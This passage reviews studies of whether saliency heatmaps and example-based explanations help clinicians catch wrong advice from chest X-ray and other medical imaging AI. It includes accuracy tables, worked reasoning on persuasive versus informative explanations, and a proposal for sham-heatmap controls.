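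| Help given | Accuracy | Change from no model, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Sound model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians who saw the heatmaps were still about nine points less accurate with the biased model than with no model. The estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or made the loss slightly worse. Their benefit with the sound model is also uncertain, because the difference between 2.9 and 4.4 points is small compared with the intervals.

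One reason for the failure may be that many participants did not know what to look for. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and colour over the bones was not an obvious warning to them. But awareness may not be enough. In Adebayo and colleagues' 200-person study, knowing about a possible shortcut did not help people use attribution maps to reject the faulty network. Bias by age is also hard to see because it appears only across many patients. The biased model gives the correct answer for an 80-year-old who does have pneumonia.

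### How a picture can persuade without informing

People tend to infer that an AI system is right when a map highlights an informative part of the image, according to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of behavioural studies. As a result, they may agree with the system more often without becoming more accurate. The inference is sound only if wrong answers usually come with worse maps.

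Suppose a network flags 100 X-rays for pneumonia and is right about 50 of them. The heatmap looks plausible for 45 of the correct flags and 45 of the wrong ones. Half of the flags with plausible heatmaps are correct, the same proportion as among all 100, so a plausible heatmap is no evidence that a flag is correct. But a reader who assumes that only 15 of the wrong flags have plausible heatmaps would expect 45 of the 60 flags with plausible heatmaps, or 75 per cent, to be correct. The extra confidence comes entirely from that assumption, which has little support in Chapagai and colleagues' results for DenseNet-121.

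Persuasion alone can even make readers look more accurate. Suppose doctors answer yes or no, and without a picture they accept 80 per cent of correct advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice. A merely persuasive picture raises both figures by ten points. An informative one raises acceptance of correct advice by ten points and lowers acceptance of wrong advice by ten. The doctors' accuracy then depends on how often the advice is correct:

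| Share of advice that is correct | No picture | Persuasive picture | Informative picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| 70% | 74% | 78% | 84% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

When all the advice is correct, the two pictures give the same result. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, which it acknowledges as a limitation, so the improvement in its title could come from either effect. A study with a very accurate model has nearly the same problem. Studies need to include enough wrong advice and report those cases separately.

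Jabbour and colleagues' study meets this requirement. The biased model's estimated harm was slightly lower with heatmaps than without them, whereas it should have been higher if the heatmaps had only persuaded clinicians. The results therefore give no sign that the heatmaps increased reliance on bad advice, although the heatmaps clearly did not prevent it.

### Reader studies since 2024

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the AI's advice. In the study, 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays: three without help, three with an AI diagnosis, three with an AI diagnosis and a heatmap, and three with an AI diagnosis and four confirmed examples of the same disease. The AI diagnosed about two thirds of the X-rays correctly.

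| Help given | Physicians' accuracy, AI right | Physicians' accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Weighting the columns by how often the AI was right gives 52 per cent both for the diagnosis alone and for the diagnosis with a heatmap. Physicians could choose whether to open the heatmap, so some may not have looked at it. The figure for examples was slightly higher, but each figure's interval extends at least 12 points on either side, and the effect of correct advice did not differ significantly between the kinds of help.

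Physicians were just as inaccurate on the X-rays in the right-hand column when they had no AI advice, so these cases were probably hard, as Solomon and colleagues suggest. They also take the low accuracy as a sign that physicians trusted the AI too much, but the row without AI weakens that interpretation.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, also varied the quality of the explanation. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students with training in chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with AI advice that was correct 70 per cent of the time. The advice came with no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct.

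Written explanations made participants rely too much on the AI's advice. Adding a heatmap reduced this, and the combination was the most useful of the four conditions. The benefit depended on whether the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. Participants could notice a wrong diagnosis when its explanation was poor, but accept it when the explanation was good. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants were more likely to agree when they saw its highly rated explanations. Making every heatmap more anatomically convincing could therefore do harm, unless heatmaps for wrong answers remain visibly worse.

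Several of the stronger studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review also found little benefit from highlighting regions. Jin and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the map. The second increase was not statistically significant, and 31 per cent of the changes the explanations prompted were wrong. Because the surgeons saw the map last, some of the small gain could have come from looking at the scan again. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis by Rezaeian and colleagues (2025), 28 clinicians became less accurate as the system added tumour locations and other detail.

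Better heatmaps might not stop radiologists from relying on wrong suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists and found that heatmaps did not reduce this reliance. The researchers had designed the heatmaps by hand, so faults in an attribution method can't explain the result.

### Examples, counterarguments and sham pictures

The more favourable results come mostly from explanations that give clinicians something to compare. According to Ud Din and colleagues, Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 clinicians similar earlier cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In a 2025 study, Cabitza and colleagues gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. This improved accuracy and calibration, meaning that the clinicians' trust more closely matched how often the system was right. Both studies were small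 and need repeating with more clinicians.

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), Ud Din and colleagues tested a system that explained its assessments of lung nodules with feature scores and typical sample nodules. When the model was right, the radiologists performed best with both kinds of explanation. But they report that the explanations raised the six participants' confidence in wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

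Examples can help doctors even if they reveal nothing about the network. A doctor who compares a patient's X-ray with four confirmed cases of pneumothorax is checking the diagnosis, and can do so just as well if the network based its answer on a chest tube. The comparison doesn't require feature maps or gradients.

A sham explanation could show whether the information in a heatmap matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes such a test, though for drug doses rather than images. The researchers shuffled the factors in an explanation and their contributions, and did not tell the doctors that the explanation was faulty. If the doctors had done as well with the shuffled version, the content of the real explanation could not have been what helped them.

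A sham heatmap has to look credible. Random specks would make readers suspicious, and a real heatmap might then do better only because it looked normal. The average disease outline that Arun and colleagues used as a baseline would be a stricter control, since it shows where a disease usually lies. If doctors did equally well with it, the patient's own heatmap would add nothing useful. The test should include wrong advice on scans that look normal, because radiologists could not reliably pick out the altered X-rays in Zhang and colleagues' study. Doctors should also record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so researchers can count how often the heatmap corrects a mistake and how often it causes one.
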